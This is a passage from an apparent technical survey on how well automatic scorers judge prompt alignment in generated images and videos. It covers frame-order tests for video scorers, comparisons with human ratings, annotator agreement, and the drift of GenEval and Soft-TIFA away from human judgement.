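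CLIP ranks last on SD-Turbo but second on FLUX.1-Schnell. The second place is surprising because CLIP can't tell left from right. Many GenEval failures are probably missing or wrong objects, which CLIP detects fairly well, and its score has almost no image-only part that could mask them. GenEval also uses a CLIP model to check colours, so some of CLIP's apparent accuracy may come from sharing the checker's mistakes. Neither reason explains the poor result on SD-Turbo. The ranking of the other scorers also varied between generators, so developers should test selection on the generator they plan to use.

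Su and colleagues compared the same scorer trained with and without CrossPairs. CrossPairs made only a small and not entirely consistent difference to best-of-n, but a large one in reward-based tuning. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on user prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using the reinforcement learning method DiffusionNFT. When the reward came from the scorer trained without CrossPairs, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to 39% at iteration 50. With CrossPairs, it rose to 61.5%. On a second generator, SANA, accuracy reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did not improve without them.

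The image-only part of the score may explain the contrast between tuning and selection. It favours the same kinds of picture for every prompt, so its effects add up over a tuning run, while the prompt-dependent part pushes in a different direction for each prompt. Liu and colleagues made this argument about PickScore and similar scorers in 2024. The effects don't add up in selection, because each choice starts from a fresh set of candidates made for that prompt.

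Using CrossPairs in the reward did not make the tuned generators' images noticeably uglier. On an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt, images from Stable Diffusion scored 6.42 with or without CrossPairs, and images from SANA scored 6.41 with them and 6.50 without. Tuning with HPSv3 as the reward also produced crisp, attractive images, but in one example the generator responded to a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background with a photorealistic portrait on black.

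These experiments used only ten generation steps and left out guidance, a common technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Su and colleagues chose these settings partly because they make the untuned images poor. Some of the gain in GenEval accuracy may therefore just replace what guidance would have supplied, and a developer who starts from a generator at its normal settings should expect a smaller gain.

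## Testing whether a video scorer notices actions and their order

The fixed-image test also works for video if a developer scores the same clip against a right and a wrong prompt. The developer can also keep the prompt and rearrange the frames, which changes the order of events but not the objects, colours or places. If the scorer measures alignment, its score should fall in both cases. *FVScore* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated video, instructs model judges to treat "temporal ordering" as part of alignment and to ignore flicker or deformation unless it makes something in the prompt unrecognisable. By that definition, if the prompt says that a dog drops a ball and then sits down, a clip in which the dog sits down first is misaligned, however good it looks.

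### Why a frame average ignores order

Many video scores average image scores over frames, so the order of the frames can't affect them. Suppose four frames show a dog with a ball in its mouth, the ball in mid-air, the ball on the floor and the dog sitting, and they score 0.28, 0.34, 0.27 and 0.31. The average is 0.30 in all 24 possible orders. Order also has no effect when ImageReward, PickScore or VQAScore is averaged over frames, or when the highest frame score is used instead of the average.

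Reversing the prompt doesn't solve the problem. "A dog sits down and then drops a ball" has a slightly different text embedding, so the average may change, perhaps to 0.302. But it changes by the same amount for the shuffled clip. If $x$ is the original clip, $x'$ the rearranged one, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the two prompts, then

$$\big[s(x,c_1)-s(x,c_2)\big]-\big[s(x',c_1)-s(x',c_2)\big]=0.$$

The scorer gives the same prompt the higher score for both clips, so it gets exactly one of the two right. If a developer tested only original clips, the scorer's accuracy could be well above or below 50% just because it scores one wording higher.

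A worse problem appears when the clip is frozen, because four copies of the mid-air frame average 0.34, which is higher than the score for the clip that shows both actions. An average can never exceed its highest term, so repeating the best frame always scores at least as well as the whole clip. Using such a score as a reward therefore does not encourage a generator to produce motion.

Real clips of the two orders can still get different average scores. If the dog sits first, some frames will show it sitting with the ball in its mouth, and those may match the prompt slightly less well than frames of it sitting with the ball on the floor. A frame scorer can therefore do better than chance on real clips without using order. Rearranging the frames of a single clip prevents this.

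### Five edits for a home-made test

The table lists edits a developer could make to the dog prompt or to a clip that matches it. Each edit should lower the score.

| Edit | Example | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the verb | "a dog catches a ball and then sits down" | A single frame may be enough to tell the verbs apart |
| Reverse the events | "a dog sits down and then drops a ball" | The scorer may favour one wording for every clip |
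| Negate an action | "a dog sits down without dropping the ball" | The scorer may dislike negative wording in general |
| Shuffle the frames | Sitting first, then the drop | Jerky motion may lower the score whatever the prompt |
| Freeze the clip | One frame repeated throughout | A scorer that rewards motion may penalise any still clip |

Each prompt edit needs a second clip for which the altered prompt is correct. For negation, the second clip would show the dog keeping hold of the ball. A scorer that ignores "without" will probably rank the two clips the same way for both prompts, since both mention a dog, a ball, dropping and sitting.

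Tests that shuffle or freeze frames need a control prompt for which order doesn't matter, such as "a dog and a ball on a lawn". Any fall in the score under that prompt comes from the damage to the video. If shuffling lowers the score by 0.05 under the prompt being tested and by 0.04 under the control, only about 0.01 can be due to order. Cutting the clip in two and swapping the halves does less damage than shuffling every frame, because motion stays smooth except at the join. Playing the clip backwards is a poor substitute because the ball would rise from the floor into the dog's mouth, and a scorer might penalise that as bad physics without comparing the order with the prompt.

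### Captions with one thing wrong

In *VideoCon*, Bansal, Bitton and colleagues (2023) used a language model to edit human-written captions of real videos on a large scale. Each edit changed an object, an action, an attribute, a count, a relation or the order of events, or added something plausible that the video doesn't show. The team wanted captions that no single frame could confirm, so for two of the three source datasets they scored each caption against every frame of its video and kept the captions whose best-matching frame scored lowest.

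Each model then scored matching and mismatched video-caption pairs. The figures below are the percentage chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one, so random guessing would give 50.

| Model | Errors written by a language model | Errors written by people | Errors written by people, harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP | 53.2 | 47.3 | 47.5 |
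| ImageBind | 57.1 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl-Video | 57.2 | 66.8 | 64.1 |
| The same, trained with captions of other videos as errors | 59.7 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| End-to-End VNLI, which scores frames singly | 67.0 | 72.4 | 65.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl-Video, trained on VideoCon | 84.6 | 78.3 | 74.4 |

Models from 2023 scored close to chance on the machine-written errors. Training with wrong captions that were near-copies of the right ones helped a great deal, but training with wrong captions taken from other videos hardly helped. CLIP's training has the same weakness, since its wrong captions come from other images.

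Some of the improvement is probably specific to the test. Training on VideoCon added 27 points on errors written by a language model but only 11.5 on errors written by people, which suggests that the model partly learned to recognise machine-made edits. The measure is stricter than a fixed-video test because it compares scores across different videos. A model could score the right caption above the wrong one for every video and still do poorly if some videos get high scores with any caption.

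These totals are a weak measure of whether a scorer notices order, because order is only one of the seven changes. The best model without VideoCon training was not given the order of the frames, yet it beat three video models on the machine-written errors. Most of the test must therefore be solvable from still pictures. Of the errors people wrote, 35% changed an object and 35% an action, while only 8% to 10% reversed the events.

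### Order in video and text embeddings

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, looked for order in the embeddings themselves. They used video encoders and language models that had mostly trained separately, so there was no cosine between a clip and its caption to measure. They compared neighbours instead. For each of $N$ clips, they found the $k$ clips with the most similar embeddings, found the $k$ captions most similar to its own caption, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared:

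$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{video}}(i)\cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

An overlap of 1 means that both encoders group the material identically.

Zhu and colleagues took 512 captioned videos and replaced each caption with one that described the same events in a different order. The overlap between video and text fell only slightly. It fell most for the video encoders that had agreed best with the text, so those encoders may record some information about order.

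The small drop is weaker evidence of insensitivity to order than it may seem, because topic separates the captions far more than order does. A caption about chopping onions and then frying them has other cooking captions as its neighbours, and so does the reordered version. The five nearest neighbours might be nearly the same for both, even if the text encoder recorded order perfectly.

A second experiment avoids this problem with 180 synthetic clips of coloured shapes. Their captions come in groups of four that use the same two colours, such as:

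- "A red circle appears after a blue circle"
- "A blue circle appears after a red circle"
- "A blue circle appears before a red circle"
- "A red circle appears before a blue circle"

The first and third captions mean the same thing, but the language models placed the first closest to the second, which contains the same words and means the opposite. The third and fourth were equally close to the first, although the third agrees with it and the fourth contradicts it. By this measure, "a dog sits down and then drops a ball" may be closer to the original prompt than "a dog sits down after it drops a ball", which describes the right order.

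If the text embedding barely distinguishes two orders of the same actions, a better video encoder won't help a similarity scorer much. The language models may still encode the order. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the layers they used. Similarity between embeddings can also miss information that a trained classifier would find, as it did with attributes in CLIP.

### Early comparisons with human ratings

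Developers more often test video scorers by comparing their scores with human ratings. In 2024 it was unclear whether using a video encoder was better than averaging an image scorer's results over frames. *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports alignment ratings from ten people for each of 2,543 videos. CLIPScore averaged over frames had a Spearman correlation of 0.343 with those ratings, while X-CLIP, which processes frames together, had a correlation of 0.257. With so many videos, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

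Wu and colleagues suggest that X-CLIP did worse because it was fine-tuned only on Kinetics, whose labels are names of actions. Another comparison in their study supports attributing the result to the training rather than to the use of video. Among question-answering scorers built on the mPLUG-Owl2 family, the video version reached 0.394 and the image version 0.358. GPT-4V, a much stronger model for its time, reached 0.486 from images.

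*FETV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports human agreement separately for prompts that specify an order of events. Three people rated videos from four generators, and real videos where available. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Scorer | Prompts about event order | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| CLIPScore after tuning on video retrieval | 0.221 | 0.309 |
| BLIPScore | 0.250 | 0.322 |
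| Otter, a video question-answering model | 0.206 | 0.114 |
| UMTScore | 0.406 | 0.425 |
| Agreement between people | 0.680 | 0.719 |

CLIPScore did no worse on prompts about order than on the rest, although an image model that scores frames can't represent order. This is probably because all four generators did poorly on order. When hardly any clip has the events in the right order, ratings vary mainly with whether the dog, the ball and the two actions appear at all, and CLIPScore responds to some of that. A good correlation on prompts about order therefore doesn't show that a scorer uses order.

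UMTScore, the scorer with the best results, uses a model trained on video and combines text with video features before producing a score. Tuning CLIP on video retrieval raised its overall correlation, with large gains for quantity and direction of motion, but slightly lowered its correlation for event order. Retrieval resembles CLIP's original training because the nouns in a caption are usually enough to find the match.

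### Alignment and overall preference in newer scorers

Newer scorers agree with people more closely, but their results depend heavily on the benchmark. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared many of them on several sets of human judgements. The first two columns of figures below are ordinary correlations with ratings of text alignment. VideoPhy-2 is a benchmark built around physical actions. The last two columns are preference accuracies on the benchmark that accompanied VideoReward, excluding pairs that people called ties.

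| Scorer | Alignment, VideoScore2's benchmark | Alignment, VideoPhy-2 | Alignment, VideoReward's benchmark | Overall preference, VideoReward's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| VideoReward | 0.48 | 0.35 | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| VisionReward | 0.45 | 0.28 | 61.2% | 67.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 0.44 | 0.35 | 36.6% | 58.8% |
| ImageReward, averaged over frames | 0.41 | 0.15 | 60.7% | 58.6% |
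| DOVER | 0.33 | 0.04 | 55.7% | 68.6% |
| VideoScore | 0.31 | 0.12 | 30.9% | 40.2% |

VideoScore2 and VideoReward each lead on their own developers' benchmark, which may be due to similar videos or annotator instructions as much as to more accurate scoring. On VideoPhy-2, which neither team built, VideoScore2 has the higher correlation. The accuracies far below 50% probably come from ties, because a scorer that gives both clips the same score gets the pair wrong whenever people preferred one.

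Text alignment should be reported separately from overall preference, because a developer who looked only at overall preference could choose a scorer that doesn't use the prompt. DOVER, for example, measures video quality and takes no prompt, yet it predicts overall preference better than VideoScore2 does. Its accuracy on text alignment is only 55.7%.

Even the alignment ratings partly track quality. DOVER's scores have a 0.33 correlation with the alignment ratings on VideoScore2's benchmark, which mixes early generators with much better recent ones. Older generators tend to be worse at both quality and alignment, so a scorer can predict alignment from blur. On VideoPhy-2, the correlation between DOVER's scores and the alignment ratings almost disappears.

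ImageReward's results suggest that averaging scores across frames hurts performance more when actions matter. ImageReward comes fairly close to several video scorers on VideoScore2's benchmark, but its correlation on VideoPhy-2 is only about 37% as high, compared with 62% to 79% for VideoScore2, VideoReward, VisionReward and UnifiedReward. However, the original VideoScore also falls to about 37%, even though it processes a clip's frames together, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

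*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also rates alignment separately, calling it instruction following. Experts rated each of 250 videos from 1 to 5 on instruction following, the coherence of the scene (including its physics) and visual quality. The table shows each model's average error on that scale (lower is better) and its rank correlation with the experts on instruction following.

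| Judge | Error, instruction following | Error, average of all three | Rank correlation, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| FIRM-Video-8B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

FIRM-Video-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the team's own data. It does much better than GPT-5 on the overall average, but that gap comes from coherence and visual quality. On instruction following, GPT-5 is at least as good.

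GPT-5's results also show that a scorer's agreement with people on one benchmark is a poor guide to its agreement on another. Its rank correlation with human ratings of alignment is 0.74 here, but its ordinary correlation on VideoScore2's benchmark was 0.23. The different statistics can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The videos, instructions and frames supplied also differed, and one set of human ratings may be noisier than the other.

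### Water in a space station

*ETVA* (2025) breaks a prompt into simple questions. A language model supplies relevant background knowledge, and a video model then answers the questions. ETVA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with human judgements, compared with 0.31 for earlier metrics. The paper criticises methods such as TIFA for asking compound questions. One example asks both whether water is pouring from a glass and whether the setting is a space station, so a "no" doesn't show which part failed.

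That question comes from a prompt for water slowly pouring out of a glass cup in a space station. *ETVA* compares two videos for this prompt. CLIPScore and VideoScore both give the higher score to the video that *ETVA*'s method rates lower. *ETVA*'s method gives that video a lower score because it shows water pouring but doesn't show how water behaves in microgravity.

CLIPScore gives this result because frames of a cup, water and the inside of a space station match most of the prompt's words, and averaging the frame scores discards the motion that shows whether the water falls or drifts. A frame with a drifting blob of water might even score lower than one with a falling stream, since photographs with "pouring" in their captions nearly always show a falling stream.

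VideoScore's ranking is harder to call a mistake, because it scores factual consistency separately from alignment. Water also doesn't pour in the ordinary sense without gravity, so a judge who reads the prompt literally might reasonably prefer the video with a visible stream.

The example is therefore better evidence that scorers disagree about physics than that they miss an action. A better test of the action would pair the pouring video with one in which the water stays in the cup. *ETVA*'s method of splitting prompts into questions would suit that test, and it could also handle order if one of the questions were "Does the dog sit down after it drops the ball?"

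### Encoder, frame sampling or labels

When a scorer fails the order test, the remedy depends on which part is responsible. If the scorer averages over frames, the averaging is responsible. Neither more training nor extra frames can make an average depend on order, so the developer has to replace the way the scorer combines frames.

If a scorer processes frames together, the next thing to check is how many frames it receives. Suppose the dog drops the ball from 40 centimetres above the floor, so the ball takes about 0.29 seconds to fall. VideoScore2 samples two frames a second, so there is a 57% chance that one of its frames shows the ball in the air. ViCLIP uses eight frames spread over the whole clip, so for a five-second clip the chance is a little under half. At eight frames a second, at least two frames would show the ball in the air.

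When no frame shows the ball falling, three frames can still establish the order: the ball in the dog's mouth, then the ball on the floor, then the dog sitting. But they don't show whether the dog dropped the ball or put it down gently, so a scorer may not detect a swapped verb even if it handles order well.

He and colleagues tested different frame rates and chose two per second, arguing that most faults last longer than half a second. Extra frames in training made little difference to the average across visual quality, alignment and physical consistency. But accuracy on alignment alone rose from 39.3% at two frames a second to 42.7% at four and 45.3% at eight, and the correlation with human ratings rose too. Their benchmark has only 500 videos, so the gain is suggestive at best, but it is in the direction one would expect if judging actions takes more frames than judging sharpness.

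Raising VideoScore2's frame rate from the two frames a second used in training to eight lowered its correlation on alignment from 0.63 to 0.58. He et al. attribute the drop to redundant frames, though the mismatch with training could explain it equally well. Developers should therefore not expect to fix a trained scorer by giving it more frames, and should report the frame rate with any published score.

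Zhu and colleagues fitted curves in *Dynamic Reflections* that can be used to estimate what extra frames add. An image encoder averaged over frames gets about 97% of the possible benefit from the first eight, according to these curves. More frames only give it more views of the same scene. The video encoder VideoMAEv2 was still improving between 16 and 80 frames, which is consistent with it using changes between frames.

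If a scorer gets enough frames and still ignores order, the fault could lie in its encoder or in its labels. To help separate the two, the developer can train a classifier on clips of both orders to predict which event came first from the scorer's internal representation of the clip. If the classifier fails, the encoder has probably lost the information. If it succeeds, the encoder has kept the information, but either training didn't require the scorer to use it or the scorer's text processing doesn't distinguish the two prompts.

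A label's definition can leave out order even when its designers considered it. The annotators for VideoScore2 had a checklist that included "sequential events", and some of the prompts deliberately described several actions. But the instruction given to the model defines alignment by the elements shown, such as characters, actions, background, quantity and weather, and doesn't mention sequence. An annotator may therefore take a mark off because a dog sat too early, and nothing in the model's instruction would explain the lower score.

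Preference labels are coarser still, since they record only which clip won. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, argue that scorers trained directly on such labels learn shortcuts. Their scorer, DeScore, writes an analysis before giving a numerical score. Annotators compared about 22,000 training pairs on objects, dynamics, environment, style and camera movement, and during reinforcement learning the scorer earns part of its reward for getting these separate judgements right. This gives it more information about why a clip won, but the order of actions has no category of its own and would have to count under dynamics.

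Evidence is mixed on whether writing an analysis helps a scorer. Wang and colleagues found that it improved preference accuracy. He and colleagues found the opposite before reinforcement learning. Their version trained without written analyses reached 54.7% on VideoReward's benchmark and 58.6% on another set of preferences, while the version trained with them reached 50.8% and 52.4%. Written analyses did help when the task was to predict a rating for a single video. These are overall results, so they don't show whether written analyses help a scorer judge alignment or order.

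FIRM-Video takes a more explicit route. For its training data, a language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance $m_i$ from 1 to 5. If $z_i$ is 1 when a model finds that the video meets requirement $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s=\frac{\sum_i m_i z_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Zhang and colleagues include the order of events among the requirements, so a clip in the wrong order should lose marks, depending on the importance assigned to order. Suppose the dog, the drop and the sitting each have importance 5, the ball 4 and the order 3. A clip that gets everything right except the order scores 19/22, or 0.86. A scorer trained on such data could agree closely with the labels while giving order very little weight, so developers who care about sequence should raise the importance of order or report the result for the order question separately.

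## Checking a scorer against human judgement

A scorer can pass every test with edited prompts and still misjudge a generator's outputs, because the generator's mistakes may not resemble those edits. To check for this, a developer needs people to judge a sample of the outputs. The right sample, question and number of annotators depend on how the developer will use the scores.

### Questions, ties and the number of annotators

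Asking annotators about image quality separately helps them judge prompt alignment. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked two yes-or-no questions about each image: whether it aligned with the prompt, and whether it was of good quality. They needed only the first answer, but included the second question to help annotators keep alignment and quality apart. For more complex prompts, they replaced the alignment question with a checklist. If an image showed a mug and a book in the right colours but with the mug on the wrong side, an annotator would tick both objects and both colours but not the relation, so a developer would learn more than from a plain "no".

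Pairwise comparisons need a rule for ties. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, present a method that checks an image one requirement at a time, then edits or regenerates it until everything passes. They had 25 volunteers compare its images with those of four alternatives, with separate questions about quality and alignment and a tie option for both. With $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses, the preference for EPIC is

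$$\frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{W+T+L}.$$

Counting each tie as half a win keeps every pair but pulls the result towards 50%. Thirty wins, ten losses and sixty ties give 60%, while leaving out the ties gives 75%, so a report should include the number of ties. On alignment, EPIC's preference rate against the same generator without refinement was 54.1%. Each pair had three ratings, which aren't independent, so Mun and colleagues resampled whole prompts to get an interval of 50.1% to 58.0%. The difference was not significant after they corrected for four comparisons.

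*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best guide to how many annotators to use. The benchmark has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether an image meets each of its prompt's requirements. To check those judgements, five annotators assessed 1,200 of them, 120 for each of ten generators, without knowing the generator or Gemini's answer. Their majority vote served as the label.

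Wang and colleagues then repeated the human ranking of generators with smaller samples. With 100 to 200 items in total, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.59 to 0.73 with the full ranking. With 600 to 800 items, which required 3,000 to 4,000 individual judgements, the average correlation was 0.90 to 0.93.

A developer who only needs to rank the generators could probably use those judgements better by having one person judge each item. With 800 items, or 80 per generator, and a pass rate of 83%, each generator's score has a standard error of about 4.2 points, mostly from the choice of items. With 4,000 items, it falls to 1.9 points. Kamath and colleagues used one annotator per image in the main study for their new benchmark because three annotators had agreed unanimously on 91% of a pilot sample. Using several annotators is worthwhile when the label on each image has to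 be right.

### How well people agree with one another

Gemini agreed with the majority label on 86% of the items in *UniGenBench++*, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 91%. These figures aren't comparable because a majority vote is more stable than one person's label. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, excluding items on which those four were evenly split, and found 94.8% agreement. By this measure, Gemini disagreed with the majority nearly three times as often as a person did.

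High agreement can also come from an uneven mix of labels. The annotators considered 992 of the 1,200 requirements met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with them 83% of the time. Gemini barely beats that, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, does worse. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, separates the judges more clearly, as does the number of unmet requirements each one wrongly passed.

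| Judge | Agreement with majority | Cohen's kappa | Unmet requirements passed, of 208 | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against the other four | 94.8% | 0.78 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 68 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 73 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 128 | 0.90 |

### Why a good ranking is not enough for tuning

Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed more than 60% of the requirements that people considered unmet, yet its ranking of the ten generators correlated with the human one at 0.90. This is partly because each generator's score averages 120 decisions, which cancels many errors. The generators also differed widely, meeting from 61% to 94% of requirements, which made them easy to rank.

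Averaging alone probably can't produce a correlation that high, though. Qwen passed 84% of the met requirements and 62% of the unmet ones. If those rates were the same for every generator, the best and worst generators would score only about 7.5 points apart, with a random error of about 3.6 points on each score. The expected correlation with the human scores would be roughly 0.5. Qwen's answers must therefore depend on something else that differs between generators, perhaps general image quality or how clearly a picture meets a requirement. That helps rank generators on a leaderboard, but might not help compare pictures from the same generator.

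Tuning and best-of-n selection involve that case. Suppose one picture has the mug on the left, as the prompt asks, another has it on the right, and a judge makes independent errors at the rates above. Qwen would score the correct picture higher 32% of the time, the wrong one higher 10% of the time, and the two equally otherwise. Nearly a quarter of its untied comparisons would therefore push the generator the wrong way. For Gemini the figures are 59% and 3%, so only about one untied comparison in 20 would do so.

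Even these figures come from items pooled across prompts and generators. For tuning, the developer should have people judge several outputs per prompt from the generator being tuned, then measure how well the scorer agrees with them within each prompt. The developer should use prompts that the generator gets right only some of the time. If all eight pictures for a prompt put the mug on the left, they can't show whether the scorer would rate them above a picture with the mug on the right.

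### How image scorers do now

Several popular scorers are only slightly better than chance at predicting a recent set of human preferences. *VIEScore2* (Du, Ku et al., 2026) tested scorers on 1,000 text-to-image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, for which experts had chosen the better image. ImageReward agreed with the experts on 53.0% of pairs, VQAScore on 53.7%, HPSv2 on 54.6% and PickScore on 57.4%. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so ImageReward's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, which were trained on human preferences, had reached 62% to 66% on the test pairs from ImageReward's own dataset.

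GPT-5.6-terra, a current vision-language model, did best with 61.4%. Du and colleagues' own evaluator, VIEScore2, only matched PickScore, but it gave both images the same score in 415 pairs, and each tie counted as half a correct answer. Excluding ties, VIEScore2 was right about 63% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra about 67%. Much of these two judges' weakness therefore comes from scores too coarse to separate the images, which are easier to fix than wrong scores. It's hard to tell how far the judges fall short of people without knowing how often experts agree with each other on these pairs.

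These are overall preferences, so we should not expect a pure alignment scorer to match them perfectly. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers with human ratings intended mainly to measure alignment, and the results depended heavily on the dataset, as they did for video scorers. VQAScore's rank correlation was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.33 on another. ImageReward's ranged from 0.13 to 0.62. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on a single subset of data for this reason.

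A scorer may also have been trained on some of the images used to test it. FGA-BLIP2, a scorer built with the EvalMuse dataset, has a correlation of 0.77 with that dataset's ratings in Marjit and colleagues' comparison but 0.92 in Du and colleagues'. Labels for the official test images aren't public, so Du and colleagues had to use other EvalMuse images, and FGA-BLIP2 had probably been trained on some of them. In Du and colleagues' comparison, its correlation on a different dataset, RichHF, was only 0.45.

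Prompts that rely on world knowledge are harder still. *Align Beyond Prompts* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,060 prompts that imply something they don't state. For example, "A chameleon camouflaged on a red leaf" implies that the chameleon is red. People rated images from eight generators on a scale from 1 to 5, and none of the older scorers in the study had a rank correlation above 0.2 with those ratings. The table combines results from the three studies.

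| Scorer | Correlation with ratings, lowest and highest of seven datasets | Correlation on world-knowledge prompts | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.11 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 to 0.53 | 0.11 | 54.6% |
| ImageReward | 0.13 to 0.62 | 0.17 | 53.0% |
| PickScore | 0.24 to 0.46 | 0.19 | 57.4% |
| VQAScore | 0.33 to 0.70 | – | 53.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' own scorer, ABPScore, reached 0.43. It has GPT-4o list the facts that the prompt implies, about nine on average, and then checks each one in the image. The older scorers may fail because they don't infer that the chameleon should be red, or because they don't register its colour in the picture. A developer could test which by adding "the chameleon is red" to the text an older scorer receives. If the correlation rose sharply, the missing inference would be the main problem.

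### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

A scorer that agreed with people when it was released may not agree with them on newer generators. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval's object detector and colour check on images from two generators of the time and images retrieved from the web. GenEval agreed with annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between annotators, and on 91% of the images where all five annotators agreed.

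Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23,226 annotations covering eight generators, the oldest from 2022. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval's score was within 3 points of the share of images that people accepted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4%, but people accepted 93.1% of the images. This gap of 17.7 points is much larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers often report on the benchmark.

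The likely cause is that generated images have changed since GenEval's detector was trained. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When the generator Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval failed the image. GenEval's prompts are also now too easy. When generators received more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators, so most of the remaining differences in GenEval scores could come from the detector's mistakes.

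An audit by Mun and colleagues also suggests that GenEval fails many correct images. They had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 of EPIC's images that GenEval had failed, and it judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. The 190 included all 16 failures on prompts for two objects, such as a baseball bat and a fork. But the auditor was itself a model. It also did not recheck the images that GenEval had passed, so 84% is not GenEval's overall error rate. EPIC's developers had an interest in the result, since their method trails two rivals on GenEval and leads on GenEval 2. But *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report from other developers on a family of image generators, also gives GenEval scores "for reference only" because of their gap from human preference.

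### What Soft-TIFA changes

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model and uses 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten objects, attributes, counts and relations. Its scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks one question about each of these elements. Templates produce both the prompts and the questions, so no element goes unchecked. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to question $i$, an image gets two scores:

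$$\text{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{GM}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean (GM) drops more when one element fails badly, and is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is satisfied.

Kamath and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, this happened 94.5% of the time for Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The gain is modest, and a stronger argument for Soft-TIFA is that it seems to stay more accurate as new generators appear. When they tried three successive Qwen models as judges, VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after the judge. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer when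 the style of the picture is unfamiliar. They acknowledge that Soft-TIFA could still drift in the long run.

The geometric mean is also too high if read as a percentage of correct images. Suppose the judge gives four elements of the mug prompt a probability of 0.95 and the mug's position 0.10. People would reject the image, but its geometric mean is 0.61. If nine elements scored 0.95 and one scored 0.10, the mean would be 0.76. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would give 0.08 for the mug image. The table compares both benchmarks with people's judgements, in percentages, using the generators' results on unexpanded prompts.

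| Generator | GenEval | People, GenEval prompts | Soft-TIFA GM | People, GenEval 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
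| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 44.6 | 31.0 |

Soft-TIFA scores Gemini 13.6 points too high, an error nearly as large as GenEval's underestimate. Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean is much closer to the share of elements that people judged correct, at 82.8% against 84.4%. The table also shows that a rank correlation can reveal little about a scorer's errors. GenEval's ranking correlates with the human one at 0.90, against 0.93 for Soft-TIFA, even though GenEval puts the generator that people rated best in third place.

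A newer judge may share mistakes with the system it scores. EPIC uses a Qwen3-VL model while refining its images, and Soft-TIFA's judge is also a Qwen3-VL model, so both may misjudge the same image. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), on self-improving image generators, reports GenEval 2 scores from a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. This helps to detect mistakes specific to one model family, but only new human labels would reveal a drift that both judges share.

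### Noise and looks in human judgements

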